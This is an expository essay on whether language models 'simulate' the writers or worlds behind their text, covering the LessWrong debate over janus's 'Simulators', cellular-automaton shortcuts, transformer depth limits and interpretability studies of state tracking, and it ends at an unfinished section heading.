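# Simulation and heuristic prediction in physics models and language models

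## Two meanings of simulation in the debate over language models

There are two broad ways to compute what a system will do next. A step-by-step simulation starts with the system's state and repeatedly applies the system's rule of change until it reaches the moment of interest. The state is the set of facts that, together with the rule, determines what happens next or how likely each outcome is. Developers train a predictor, by contrast, on records of the system's past behaviour. It estimates the next state, or the probability of each thing that could come next, and need not follow the steps that the system itself went through. Scientists have long simulated planets, fluids and the atmosphere from equations, and they now also train predictors on the same systems. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predict text. Since 2022, people have argued about whether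 these models also simulate something, such as the writers of the text or the world it describes. Much of that argument comes from two different uses of the word "simulation".

### How a predictor of text becomes a writer of text

A language model processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which includes common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks and line breaks. Software turns each token into a list of numbers, and a neural network transforms these lists in a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the previous layer's output, using adjustable numbers called parameters. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one prediction, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "three plus three is", a good model puts most of the probability on "six". Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the network.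 This limits the serial depth of a forward pass, which is the number of computations that must happen one after another because each needs the previous one's result.

Developers train the network on an enormous body of text. At every position in every document, the network takes the text so far as input and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. Its prediction is scored by the log-loss, −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. The training program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, then moves on to more text. Zack M. Davis, a participant in the debate, describes this as plain curve fitting, in which training uses many pairs of x and y to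 adjust a function's parameters so that it is less wrong about y.

Log-loss is lowest on average when a model's predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose that in some context "yes" follows 70% of the time and "no" 30%. A model that gives "yes" the probability q has an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is smallest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. The loss is 0.69 for a model with q = 0.5 and 1.39 for an overconfident model with q = 0.99. Because the minimum is above zero, even the best possible predictor has some loss wherever the text could really have gone either way.

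To generate text from such a model, software draws one token at random according to the predicted probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. Repeating this many times produces a rollout, a long output made by feeding a predictor's own outputs back to it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used the same idea around 1950 to compose sample sentences from tables of letter and word frequencies. Drawing one token at a time works because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If every prediction were exactly right, rollouts would have the same distribution as the training text.

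Developers call a model at this stage a base model. They turn it into an assistant through post-training, adjusting its parameters to favour the replies they prefer in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, *The Persona Selection Model*, 2026). The debate over simulation began with base models.

### The model as a law of physics

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, two people writing as janus published an essay called *Simulators* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Theorists speculating about advanced AI before any existed had sorted it into a few types, including agents that pursue built-in goals, genies that carry out commands, and oracles that answer questions. Scott Alexander retells that history in Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*. None of these types fitted GPT-3, the OpenAI base model that janus had spent many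 hours using. Given a question, GPT-3 might answer it, add more questions, or continue a story in which somebody had asked it. It would write a villain's scheme and then the villain's downfall, with no sign of preferring either.

janus proposed to think of the trained model as something like a law of physics. The text so far is the state, the model is the rule that carries it forward by one token, and the characters in the text are things that evolve under the rule. They called these characters simulacra. Their comparison was with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, in which a small pattern known as a glider crawls across the grid. The glider moves and the rule doesn't. In the same way a character in a rollout may have goals and beliefs while the model that produces the character has no goal of that sort. The essay makes the point with a school test: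 when a pupil gets an answer wrong, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have failed to master the course, since the same laws also carried along the pupil who got it right. A single bad answer from a language model, on this view, tells us about one prompt and one character, and rather little about what other prompts would bring out.

The essay also makes a stronger claim about what training does. With unlimited records of a system, starting from every possible condition, one could count how often each outcome followed each condition. The resulting table would contain the same information as the system's laws. Real records are finite, so a table is no help in a situation that nobody recorded. But if the records have regularities, a compact rule can replace the table and fill its gaps, and a better rule means a lower loss. janus concluded that training on prediction pushes a model to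 recover the "physics" of its data, and that as the model improves, its rollouts become increasingly hard to tell from the real thing. By "physics" janus meant regularities of meaning in text, including the tendency of overambitious villains to fail, rather than the motion of atoms.

janus attached two caveats to this, both listed as open questions. First, a page of text leaves out most of what led its writer to the next word, so the "initial condition" given to the model badly underdetermines its source. Second, the training data are a limited sample, and many different rules may predict that sample equally well but give different predictions outside it. The second caveat seems to me more important than its place in a list suggests.

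The argument from compression shows that a good predictor must have found some compact rule, but not that this rule is the one that produced the data.

### The review and the replies to it

LessWrong reviews older posts every year. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) announced one such round in December 2023, and *Simulators* ranked third by votes among the 339 nominated posts. During the review phase, which ended on 14 January 2024, Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs the forum, wrote that he had thought about the essay a great deal and believed its core thesis was wrong.

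Habryka began by defining a simulator as something that predicts a system by working out how it changes from one moment to the next, then applying that transition repeatedly until the target time. A model that simulated the whole Earth this way, including the people who wrote its training data, could reach a perfect score, but it would need an enormous amount of computation. Nothing close to that happens inside GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

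Habryka's best example concerns cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a piece of text into a short jumble of characters. Computing the hash is easy, but recovering the text from it is practically impossible. Suppose a web page lists a hash and then the text behind it. The person who made the page started with the text, computed the hash, and pasted the two in reverse order. A predictor reading from the top has to produce the text from the hash. Simulating the person's actions in the order they happened won't help, because the person never solved that problem. No model will solve it either, but Habryka expected models to solve milder problems of the same kind, such as hard arithmetic or an obscure question of geography, directly rather than by simulating the person who wrote the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Habryka also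 pointed out that human actors do many things their characters never do, such as thinking about the period of the play and which scenes will be difficult.

Davis replied that Habryka had missed the point. He agreed that language models are predictors and that they probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward, and he conceded that janus might have picked a better word. He thought the important point was the discovery that fitting a curve to the internet copies intelligence out of data, which didn't fit anyone's list of AI types from 2014. Another commenter distinguished the correct reading, in which sampling from GPT is a simulation whose world is the text, from the mistaken one, in which GPT contains a representation of the physical Earth and moves it forward to find the next word. Several others agreed that the essay makes almost no claim about what happens inside the network.

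One commenter compared language models to weather forecasting models. Conventional forecasting models divide the atmosphere into many cells and compute how each affects its neighbours. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, was trained on past weather and predicts the next state directly, with far less computation. The commenter claimed that a language model resembles GraphCast rather than the grid model. The comparison is helpful, but he wanted to reserve "emulation" for the detailed grid and "simulation" for the learned imitation. This vocabulary is unhelpful because climate scientists commonly use "emulator" for a statistical substitute that needs less computation.

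Habryka answered that the weak reading predicts very little, because almost any system that feeds its output back into itself would count as a simulator. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, runs through possible continuations of a chess game state by state, but calling it a simulator doesn't help anyone predict its moves. A fair reply was that AlphaZero, given the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, would not continue like Carlsen, because its training favored winning moves over matching recorded ones. By contrast, a prompt can steer a model that has learned to predict varied text.

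Another defender of the essay summarized its useful content as a rule of thumb. One can guess what a base model will write by asking what real process most likely produced the text so far, and then what that process would write next. He conceded that the rule is false if taken literally, since a model won't factor a huge number just because the page's author knew the factors. Habryka thought the rule was little more than a restatement of the training task. He added that current models contain more knowledge than any living person, so some of their output doesn't correspond to any real process.

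The defenders have the stronger case about what janus claimed. Their reading leads to some expectations about base models, chiefly that competence and character will vary with the prompt, but these follow from the training objective and don't indicate where the imitation will fail. Habryka's worry about readers was also well founded. He had met people who inferred that language models could never beat humans at a task because they only simulate humans, and the forum's summary page described the learned physics as the mechanics of our world, which even the essay's defenders called an overclaim. When *Simulators* was mentioned in the discussion of *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* as a post that nobody had disputed, a commenter cited objections from both Habryka and the researcher Alex Turner. Turner credited janus with exposing the gap in earlier theories but saw no use in describing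 language models as "simulating stuff".

### One story, two questions

Marks and colleagues print a short story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he has been trying to get the same job for months. David has to choose between his friend and his ambition, and he writes her a lukewarm reference.

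Just before "lukewarm", the text so far goes into the network, a forward pass gives a probability to every token, and software draws one. If it had drawn "glowing", David would have become a better friend, and every later prediction would have followed from that. Over the whole paragraph, a state changes step by step under a fixed rule, and two people with motives take shape in it. This is simulation in the rollout sense. Whether to accept the word is mostly a matter of definition, although commenters on a later critique, *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, raised a reasonable objection to the term "state". In physics, the present state is usually enough to predict what comes next without knowing the past. If the state is the entire text so far, it includes the whole past, and any process can be described that way.

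The forward pass could have made "lukewarm" likely in several ways. The network may have represented David's beliefs and desires and updated them step by step through his deliberation, which would be a small simulation in Habryka's sense. It may instead have held a summary, that David is a rival and is hiding it, and gone straight from that to faint praise. Or it may have relied on little more than which words tend to appear together, since references in stories about rivals are often lukewarm. All of these would produce the same word, so the story can't show whether the network did anything like the step-by-step updating that the internal sense of simulation requires.

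Marks and colleagues write that a completion like this requires modelling what Linda and David believe and want. They are describing what the network represents, and don't go as far as claiming that it steps those beliefs through time. They report better evidence than the story from Templeton and colleagues, who found patterns of internal activity that are strong when a model processes text by sycophantic or sarcastic people. Artificially adding those patterns made the Assistant sycophantic or sarcastic too. So the model uses a shared representation of the trait, though it is still not known how it gets from the trait to the sentence.

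A rollout can also be a simulation in both senses. If a model writes out its working, each intermediate result becomes part of the text, and the next forward pass can start from it. The rollout can therefore carry out a long step-by-step simulation, such as successive generations of the Game of Life, even if no single pass could do more than one step. A correct final answer may depend entirely on the written steps, so testing what a forward pass can do by itself requires asking for the answer without them.

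Even in the rollout sense, it is unclear what the rollout simulates. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* describes giving a base model the opening of a mock news report in which the politician John McCain tends bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, it estimates that the model assigned a probability of about 90% to the text coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The model could hardly have identified which of the paper's writers was responsible, or the year. Its next-token probabilities therefore mix the continuations of many possible writers and don't match any single one. One reader replied that he had always pictured a distribution over possible worlds, which narrows as the text goes on. Its author accepted that as the right reading of janus, but said that people don't normally mean this by a simulation.

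Researchers still use the word "simulation" for language models. Marks and colleagues describe a language model as an author and the Assistant as a character in its story. In one version of this view, the model is a "simulation engine". They use the distinction between author and character to explain odd mistakes. When an assistant that can do advanced mathematics says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, they suspect a limit of the author rather than a trait of the character, just as a novelist who is wrong about the boiling point of water will write characters who are wrong about it. They leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour this view explains. Post-training gives some reason for that caution, because it rewards preferred replies, and the model's probabilities afterwards need not match the frequencies of any body of text.

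### Why good prediction can give bad rollouts

janus expected rollouts to approach the training text as the loss falls. At the limit this is a theorem: perfect predictions give rollouts with exactly the right distribution. Every real model falls short of the limit, and *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* contains a neat demonstration of how much room that leaves.

Someone could add to an existing language model's vocabulary one token that never occurs in the training text. The altered model would give this token a probability of 1% at each step until it first appears, scaling down the other probabilities to make room, and 100% at every step afterwards. Since the token never appears in real text, the only effect there is that each correct token gets 0.99 of its former probability, which raises the loss by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 per token. In a rollout, however, each step has a 1%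 chance of drawing the token. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps without it is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so almost every long rollout becomes text that could not have come from the source.

The loss need not rise at all. Suppose that every document begins with 30 tokens that are the hash of the next 30, which are random. A model that generates its own document will write a plausible-looking hash and then fail to find any text that matches it. Checking for a match is easy, though, so the model could detect from the mismatch that it was reading its own output. Because the hash always matches in real documents, the model could do anything after a mismatch without affecting its training loss.

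Both examples are contrived, and neither is evidence that ordinary models contain such switches. They do show that a low loss on real text doesn't guarantee faithful rollouts, because in a rollout the predictor's own output becomes part of its context. Small errors can also make a rollout unfaithful, without any switch. The author had seen models fall into loops of repetition that are very rare in human writing, though he was not certain that the gap between prediction and generation was the cause. A simulation that uses a slightly wrong rule at each step also drifts, so drift alone isn't enough to tell which kind of computation is being done.

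### What would tell a simulation from a heuristic

A heuristic is a rule that gives the right answer on some range of inputs without following the process that produces that answer. For example, the rule "The sun will rise tomorrow at about the time it rose today" works in London. It ignores the Earth's orbit and rotation, and it fails in the far north on the day the polar night begins. That day is out of distribution for anyone who learned the rule in London, meaning that it differs from the training data in a way that affects the prediction. A new city at London's latitude would also differ from the training data, but the rule would still work there.

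A world model is an internal representation of a system's state and the rule by which it changes, which a predictor uses to make predictions. A predictor with a world model can still skip steps. For example, someone who knows how the Earth turns can use a formula to compute the time of sunrise a year from now without computing each day in between. A computation that reaches the result of many steps in fewer steps is called a shortcut. Some shortcuts are exact, such as the formula n(n + 1)/2 for the sum of the first n whole numbers, and others are approximate.

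The training task doesn't settle which of these a network will contain. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares training to evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction without making people think about reproduction while they do sums. He cites research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which depends on how many characters the line already holds. A separate internal feature for each possible count would take up too much of the network's capacity, and a single quantity that grows with the count would be too coarse. Instead, the network places the count along a twisting curve in a six-dimensional space and compares it with the expected line length by what amounts to a rotation. The network therefore represents a relevant fact and computes with it,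 without using a table of which token tends to follow which or simulating a typist.

Researchers can test how a predictor works in several ways, each of which can mislead if used alone. They can try it on starting states or rules that its training never covered. A simulation with the right rule should still work there, while a heuristic should fail outside its range. But an exact shortcut would also pass, and a step-by-step simulation that had learned a slightly wrong rule might fail. Researchers can also vary the number of steps between the question and the answer. If the network simulates each step, the computation it needs should grow with that number, and its accuracy should fall sharply once the steps exceed its serial depth, whereas a shortcut need not fail at that point.

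Researchers can also look for evidence inside the network. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen variable, such as the position of a planet or David's attitude to Linda, from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains this information, but not that the network uses it, so researchers then change the activity and watch the output. If they alter the represented state and the prediction changes as the system's rule requires, the representation helps produce the prediction. To show a simulation in Habryka's sense, they would also need to find the intermediate states, in the right order, each computed from the one before.

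## Which steps a predictor of cellular automata can skip

A one-dimensional cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that all update at once in steps. Each cell's new value depends only on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight different patterns, from 000 to 111, so a rule is a list of eight new values, one for each pattern. There are 2^8 = 256 such lists, and the physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight values as a binary number. Because the state and the rule are fully known, we can work out exactly which steps a predictor could skip.

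The value of one cell after T steps depends on three cells in the row before, five in the row before that, and 2T + 1 cells in the starting row. A step-by-step simulation fills in this triangle with T^2 updates, or a million when T is 1,000. Many processors can share the updates within a row, but each row depends on the one before it, so the simulation still takes 1,000 sequential steps.

### Jumping ahead in Rule 90

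Rule 90 sets each cell to the exclusive-or of its two neighbours, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Write ⊕ for exclusive-or and a(i, t) for the value of cell i at step t:

a(i, t + 1) = a(i − 1, t) ⊕ a(i + 1, t)

Applying the rule twice gives four terms:

a(i, t + 2) = a(i − 2, t) ⊕ a(i, t) ⊕ a(i, t) ⊕ a(i + 2, t)

The two middle terms are the same, and the exclusive-or of any value with itself is 0, so they cancel. This leaves the original rule with the distance doubled. The same cancellation works on the two-step rule, then on the four-step rule, and so on. After 2^k steps, each cell's value is the exclusive-or of the initial values of the two cells 2^k places to its left and right.

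Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps cover 1,000 steps. Each jump replaces one cell with two earlier ones, so a single cell after 1,000 steps is the exclusive-or of 64 cells in the starting row. Computing it takes 63 operations instead of a million updates. Looking 1,024 steps ahead takes only one operation, because 1,024 is a power of two and the result depends on only two starting cells.

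This shortcut is exact, so a network that had learned it would give the right answer for every starting row, however unlike its training data, while skipping 994 of the 999 intermediate rows.

### What is known about Rule 110

In Rule 110, a 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1 (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). Nobody has found a cancellation like Rule 90's for this rule, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists, because in 2004 Cook published a proof that Rule 110 is universal. This means that, with a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation that a computer can.

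*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) sets out the proof in two steps. The first shows that some cyclic tag system can imitate a universal computer. A cyclic tag system is a very simple machine that works on a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of words. It deletes the string's first symbol, then adds the next word on the list to the end of the string if that symbol was a 1, or skips the word if it was a 0. After the last word, it returns to the top of the list. The second step shows that Rule 110 can imitate the cyclic tag system from the first step, using small patterns that travel along the row and collide.

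Universality rules out a general method for answering questions with no time limit, such as whether a given pattern will ever appear. Such a method could also determine whether any given program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Universality has much weaker implications for predicting a cell after T steps, which is always possible by running the rule. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that polynomial time is enough for Cook's construction to imitate a program, meaning that the number of steps grows only as some fixed power of the program's running time. Researchers had at first assumed that the construction needed exponential time, so that even a short program could take an astronomical number of steps to imitate. In that case, a shortcut might have skipped only steps added by the construction, rather than any of the program's own computation.

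According to *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009), their result makes predicting Rule 110 P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Predicting Rule 110 is in P because T^2 updates suffice. "Complete" means that every other problem in P can be translated into a Rule 110 prediction with little computation. If a polynomial number of processors could predict Rule 110 with a serial depth that grew only like a power of log T, every problem in P would have a similar parallel solution. Problems with such solutions form the class NC. Most complexity theorists believe that NC is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it.

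Even a proof would not exclude smaller savings, such as a method whose depth grew like the square root of T or one that worked for most starting rows. A predictor can also always save a fixed factor by looking answers up in a table. A table for jumping ten steps at once needs an entry for each pattern of 21 cells, about two million in all. A table for twenty steps needs more than two trillion entries, so larger jumps soon become impractical.

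The 2009 paper also constructs P-complete automata that are deliberately slow, taking at least n^2 steps to simulate n steps of some machine. When the starting row encodes that machine, a predictor can run the machine directly and skip nearly all of the automaton's steps. So P-completeness doesn't show that every step is necessary. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) go too far in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* when they infer from Rule 110's universality that finding a cell's value requires simulating each step in sequence. Elsewhere they acknowledge that their argument assumes some problems in P have no fast parallel solution, and that it concerns worst cases and exact answers.

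### Irreducible in detail, predictable in outline

Wolfram had proposed a stronger property than P-completeness, which he called computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to learn its state after a million steps than to run all million steps. He conjectured from numerical experiments that most automata with complex-looking behaviour are irreducible, and he suggested that irreducible processes in nature explain why complex physical systems are hard to model.

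Israeli and Goldenfeld pointed out in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that physicists rarely need every detail. A physical model is usually correct only down to a certain scale anyway. They looked for ways to coarse-grain automata, which means describing them with fewer variables or longer time steps so that fine detail drops out. Weather records do this when they give one value for a wide patch of atmosphere.

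Their method groups the cells into blocks of N and assigns each block a single coarse value. It succeeds if some simpler automaton can update the coarse values by itself. If f is the original rule, g the coarse rule and C the translation from cells to coarse values, then for every starting row a:

C(f applied N·t times to a) = g applied t times to C(a)

A choice of blocks works if running the full system and then blurring the result gives the same answer as blurring first and then running the coarse system. To test a choice, Israeli and Goldenfeld computed what N steps of the original rule do to every possible group of three neighbouring blocks. The choice failed if two groups looked the same after blurring but led to blocks with different coarse values.

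Blurring can lose information by merging blocks that would have behaved identically. The lost distinction was then redundant, and the coarse system is just as complex as the original. The coarse system can be simpler only if the merged blocks lead to different futures and blurring always removes the differences between them.

Rule 146 is an example of the second case. Its rows look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and gave a block the value 1 if it was 111 and 0 otherwise. The coarse values then follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1. A run of 1s under Rule 128 loses one cell from each end at every step, so its future is easy to calculate. One coarse step covers three steps of Rule 146. After 3,000 steps, a given block is 111 only if all 6,003 cells centred on it started as 1s, which almost never happens with a random starting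 row. This prediction is exact and takes little computation, but it leaves out almost everything that makes Rule 146 look complicated.

Researchers have found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, which include the random-looking Rule 30, but this may only reflect limited computing power. One coarse version of Rule 110 is trivial. It relies on the fact that the rule never produces the pattern 01010, so the pattern can only appear in the starting row. If that pattern counts as 1 and every other block of five cells as 0, the coarse row is all 0s from the first step onwards. Other coarse versions of Rule 110 keep more detail but save less. With blocks of eleven cells, the saving was 463 of the 2,048 block states.

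Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that an irreducible system can be predictable if one asks coarse enough questions. The principle is sound, but there is little support for it in interesting cases. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule they regarded as proven irreducible, and its predictable coarse version retains almost no information. Rule 146 has a more informative coarse version, but nobody had proved it irreducible. They could also build an example by giving every cell both a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128, then ignoring the letters. One has to discover separately for each real system whether it has a useful coarse description.

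### How many steps fit in a forward pass

Most language models are transformers. In each layer, an attention step brings information to each position in the text from earlier positions, and a small network then processes the result. The model does this for all positions in the prompt at the same time, so a longer prompt adds parallel computation but does not increase the number of steps that must happen in order. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers whether its prompt contains ten tokens or a thousand.

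William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this observation into a theorem in 2023. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC0, as long as the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates, however long the input. These circuits can include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

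TC0 circuits can predict Rule 90 any number of steps ahead with a fixed number of layers. A cell's state after T steps is the exclusive-or of certain starting cells, and the binary digits of T determine which ones. Because a majority gate can take any number of inputs, the circuits can compute this exclusive-or by counting the 1s among those cells and checking whether the count is odd.

For Rule 110, a fixed-depth transformer that gave the right answer for every starting row and every T would put all of P inside TC0, which would be even more surprising than P and NC being equal. But the theorem concerns what happens as the row and T grow, so it doesn't imply that a particular network must fail at 50 steps or at 500. With lookup tables, one layer can cover more than one step, so the number of layers isn't a strict limit on the number of steps.

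AI systems proved several important results in complexity theory in 2026, but the results don't appear to affect the assumptions behind these claims. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes such as TC0, NC and P. Still, such assumptions can fail. Since 1999 researchers had based many claims that no shortcut exists on the exponential-time hypothesis, which sets a minimum running time for a standard logic puzzle. OpenAI disproved it in October (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The hypothesis concerned total running time, not parallel computing, so its failure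 doesn't provide a shortcut for Rule 110.

### Shortcuts that transformers learn

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies a simpler kind of system, the finite automaton, which reads a sequence of symbols one at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. A light switch that receives the commands "toggle" and "do nothing" is an automaton with two states. The obvious way to find its state after 100 commands is to follow them in order.

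A predictor can also use a general shortcut, which treats each command as a table listing the next state for every possible current state. It can merge two neighbouring tables into one that gives their joint effect. Repeatedly merging pairs reduces 100 tables to one in seven rounds, without using the automaton's actual state in any round. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this for any finite automaton, using a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. The method doesn't help with Rule 110, because a row of 1,000 cells has 2^1,000 possible states and the tables would be impossibly large.

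Many automata have shortcuts of fixed depth. The light switch needs only one layer, which counts the toggles and checks whether the number is odd. A 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes shows how to break larger automata into simple parts. For solvable automata, these parts are counters and resettable memory units, and each fits in one layer. The total depth therefore depends on the number of states, not the length of the sequence. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves a related result by stacking one block of layers for each part, so that the blocks' depths add up.

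Liu, Ash and colleagues found a solution with only two layers for tracking the position of a walker told to move left or right on a line with a wall at each end. It works by finding the last time the walker was at a wall.

The exceptions are automata that can shuffle five or more objects in enough different ways. A fixed-depth transformer can't track these for every input length unless TC0 equals NC1, the class of problems that simpler circuits can solve with logarithmic depth. Most experts think this equality is false too, but nobody has disproved it.

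These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training might not find them. Liu, Ash and colleagues therefore trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. The networks trained on at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so they couldn't succeed by memorising. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. But training was unstable, and many runs did worse.

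The learned shortcuts were less reliable on sequences unlike those in training. On the light-switch task, half the symbols in training were toggles on average, so nearly all the sequences contained between 35 and 65 toggles. Accuracy fell when the researchers made toggles much rarer or more common. They suspected that the network was counting toggles and had learned which counts are odd only for the counts it had seen. When they sorted the test sequences by number of toggles, the errors occurred at the unfamiliar counts. A network that used the Rule 90 shortcut would have the same problem, since the last step of that shortcut is also to check for an odd number of 1s.

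The transformers' accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a state forward, stayed at 100% in both tests. The transformers seem to have learned a method for the light switch that is exact in principle, but they learned only part of it, so from their outputs alone it looks just like a heuristic.

### Tracking a shuffled row of objects

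Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside the networks to see which method they used. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 instructions for rearranging three or five objects. The models had to give the resulting order after each instruction. The main model, Pythia-160M, has 12 layers, so if each layer carried out one rearrangement, it would cover only about a dozen of the 100.

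Li, Guo and Andreas first predicted what each layer of the network would do under several possible methods. Each layer would process one more rearrangement if the network simulated the sequence step by step, or double the length of the stretch processed if it used the merging method. They then trained probes to read the current order from each layer. They also changed the first rearrangement in a sequence and ran the model on the altered version. During that run, they replaced the model's internal activity with activity from the original sequence, at one layer and over one opening stretch at a time, to see which replacements restored the original answer.

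Both tests showed the doubling pattern and no sign of step-by-step simulation. The networks combined the rearrangements into joint effects, as in the general shortcut, without first working out the order of the objects after each intermediate step. So they gave correct answers about a changing state without being simulators in Habryka's sense.

Some of the models also used a heuristic. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and a network can compute which for the whole sequence in a fixed number of layers. This property rules out half of the possible final orders, 60 out of 120 for five objects. These models computed the even-or-odd property first and used a version of merging for the rest. The other models used merging alone and generally did better on long sequences. All of the models were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences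 and then failed abruptly. In the models with the heuristic, the even-or-odd property stayed correct on longer sequences than the full answer did.

Small differences in training, sometimes just the order of the examples, determined which method a model learned. About half of the GPT-2 models learned each method. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to use merging alone, but training them on the even-or-odd question beforehand switched them to the mixed method. An exact method with fixed depth also exists for three objects, but the researchers found no evidence that any model had learned it. The tests can rule out a method more firmly than they can confirm one. It is also unknown whether language models use merging to follow the events in a story.

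### What written steps add

A transformer that writes down its intermediate results can compute more sequential steps than its depth allows in a single pass, because the chain of dependent computations then grows with the length of the text.

Suppose, for example, that a language model writes out the cellular automaton Rule 110 row by row, on a ring of 1,000 cells. To produce each new cell, it has to find three cells in the previous row and look up one of eight answers. Those cells are 1,001, 1,000 and 999 tokens back, except at the two ends of a row, where one neighbour is at the opposite end of the previous row. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives a short program for such a step that works for rows of any width. It is written in RASP-L, a programming language designed to reflect what transformers can compute. After a million tokens, the model has written 1,000 rows, and the rollout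 is a full step-by-step simulation.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues build on two theorems from 2024 about this kind of writing, known as chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers that can write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, but that they gain little from a logarithmic number. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that about T written steps are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue from these results that models must take more steps in sequence to solve problems such as predicting automata, because adding more parallel computation is not enough. In support, they cite experiments on mathematics questions in which one long chain of reasoning did better than a vote among several short ones with the same total number of tokens.

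They also prove that repetition alone doesn't provide this depth. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it over many rounds. If the network that removes the noise is limited to TC0 and well trained for this task, and the output has a fixed size, then the whole process is still limited to TC0, even with infinitely many rounds. The output settles so quickly that a fixed number of rounds gets close enough. A chain of thought differs because it grows, and each new token can record a result that later steps need.

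Liu, Ash and colleagues found that writing out the steps also helps in practice. They trained transformers to write out each state of the automaton and attend mostly to recent tokens. These networks stayed perfectly accurate on longer sequences and on unfamiliar proportions of toggles, as the recurrent networks did.

The model needs a forward pass for every token and risks an error at each one. A model that gets each cell right with probability 0.999999 has a 37% chance of writing a million cells without a mistake. In Rule 110, a single wrong cell can change much of what follows.

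### Learning the rule itself

Written steps are useful only if the network has learned the right step. This is easy when there is only one rule to learn. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) reports that standard transformers of every size tested scored 100 on a known rule. They did much worse on "unseen worlds", where networks with two, four, six and eight layers scored 25.8, 85.6, 37.3 and 52.7, respectively. Greater size didn't solve the problem. Unfamiliarity wasn't the main cause either, since scores on "seen worlds" were only one to three points higher.

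A small change in design was far more effective. Giving the two-layer network direct access to the three-by-three patch around each cell in the latest frame raised its score on unseen worlds from 25.8 to 99.9. Another design scored 100 with only 2,600 parameters, compared with 6.6 million in the eight-layer transformer. The step took little computation, and the standard networks failed because their design didn't lead them to use the right cells.

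A network can also work out an unfamiliar rule from examples in its input. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) tests this in two-layer transformers, using rules held out of training. The first rows of each test contain every possible neighbourhood at least once, so a network can in principle make each prediction by finding an earlier instance of the same neighbourhood and copying the cell value that followed.

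*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that transformers can go beyond copying answers they have seen. The experiment hides the outputs of certain neighbourhoods throughout training, so the network cannot copy them. In Rule 150, each new cell is the exclusive-or of the three cells above it, so the pattern 101 gives 0. The patterns that differ from it in one cell (001, 111 and 100) all give 1, so a guess based on resemblance would be wrong. But a wrong value in a hidden cell leads to wrong values in visible cells one step later, and training penalises those errors, so the network can learn the missing output from its effect on later cells.

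## Planetary orbits predicted with and without Newton's law

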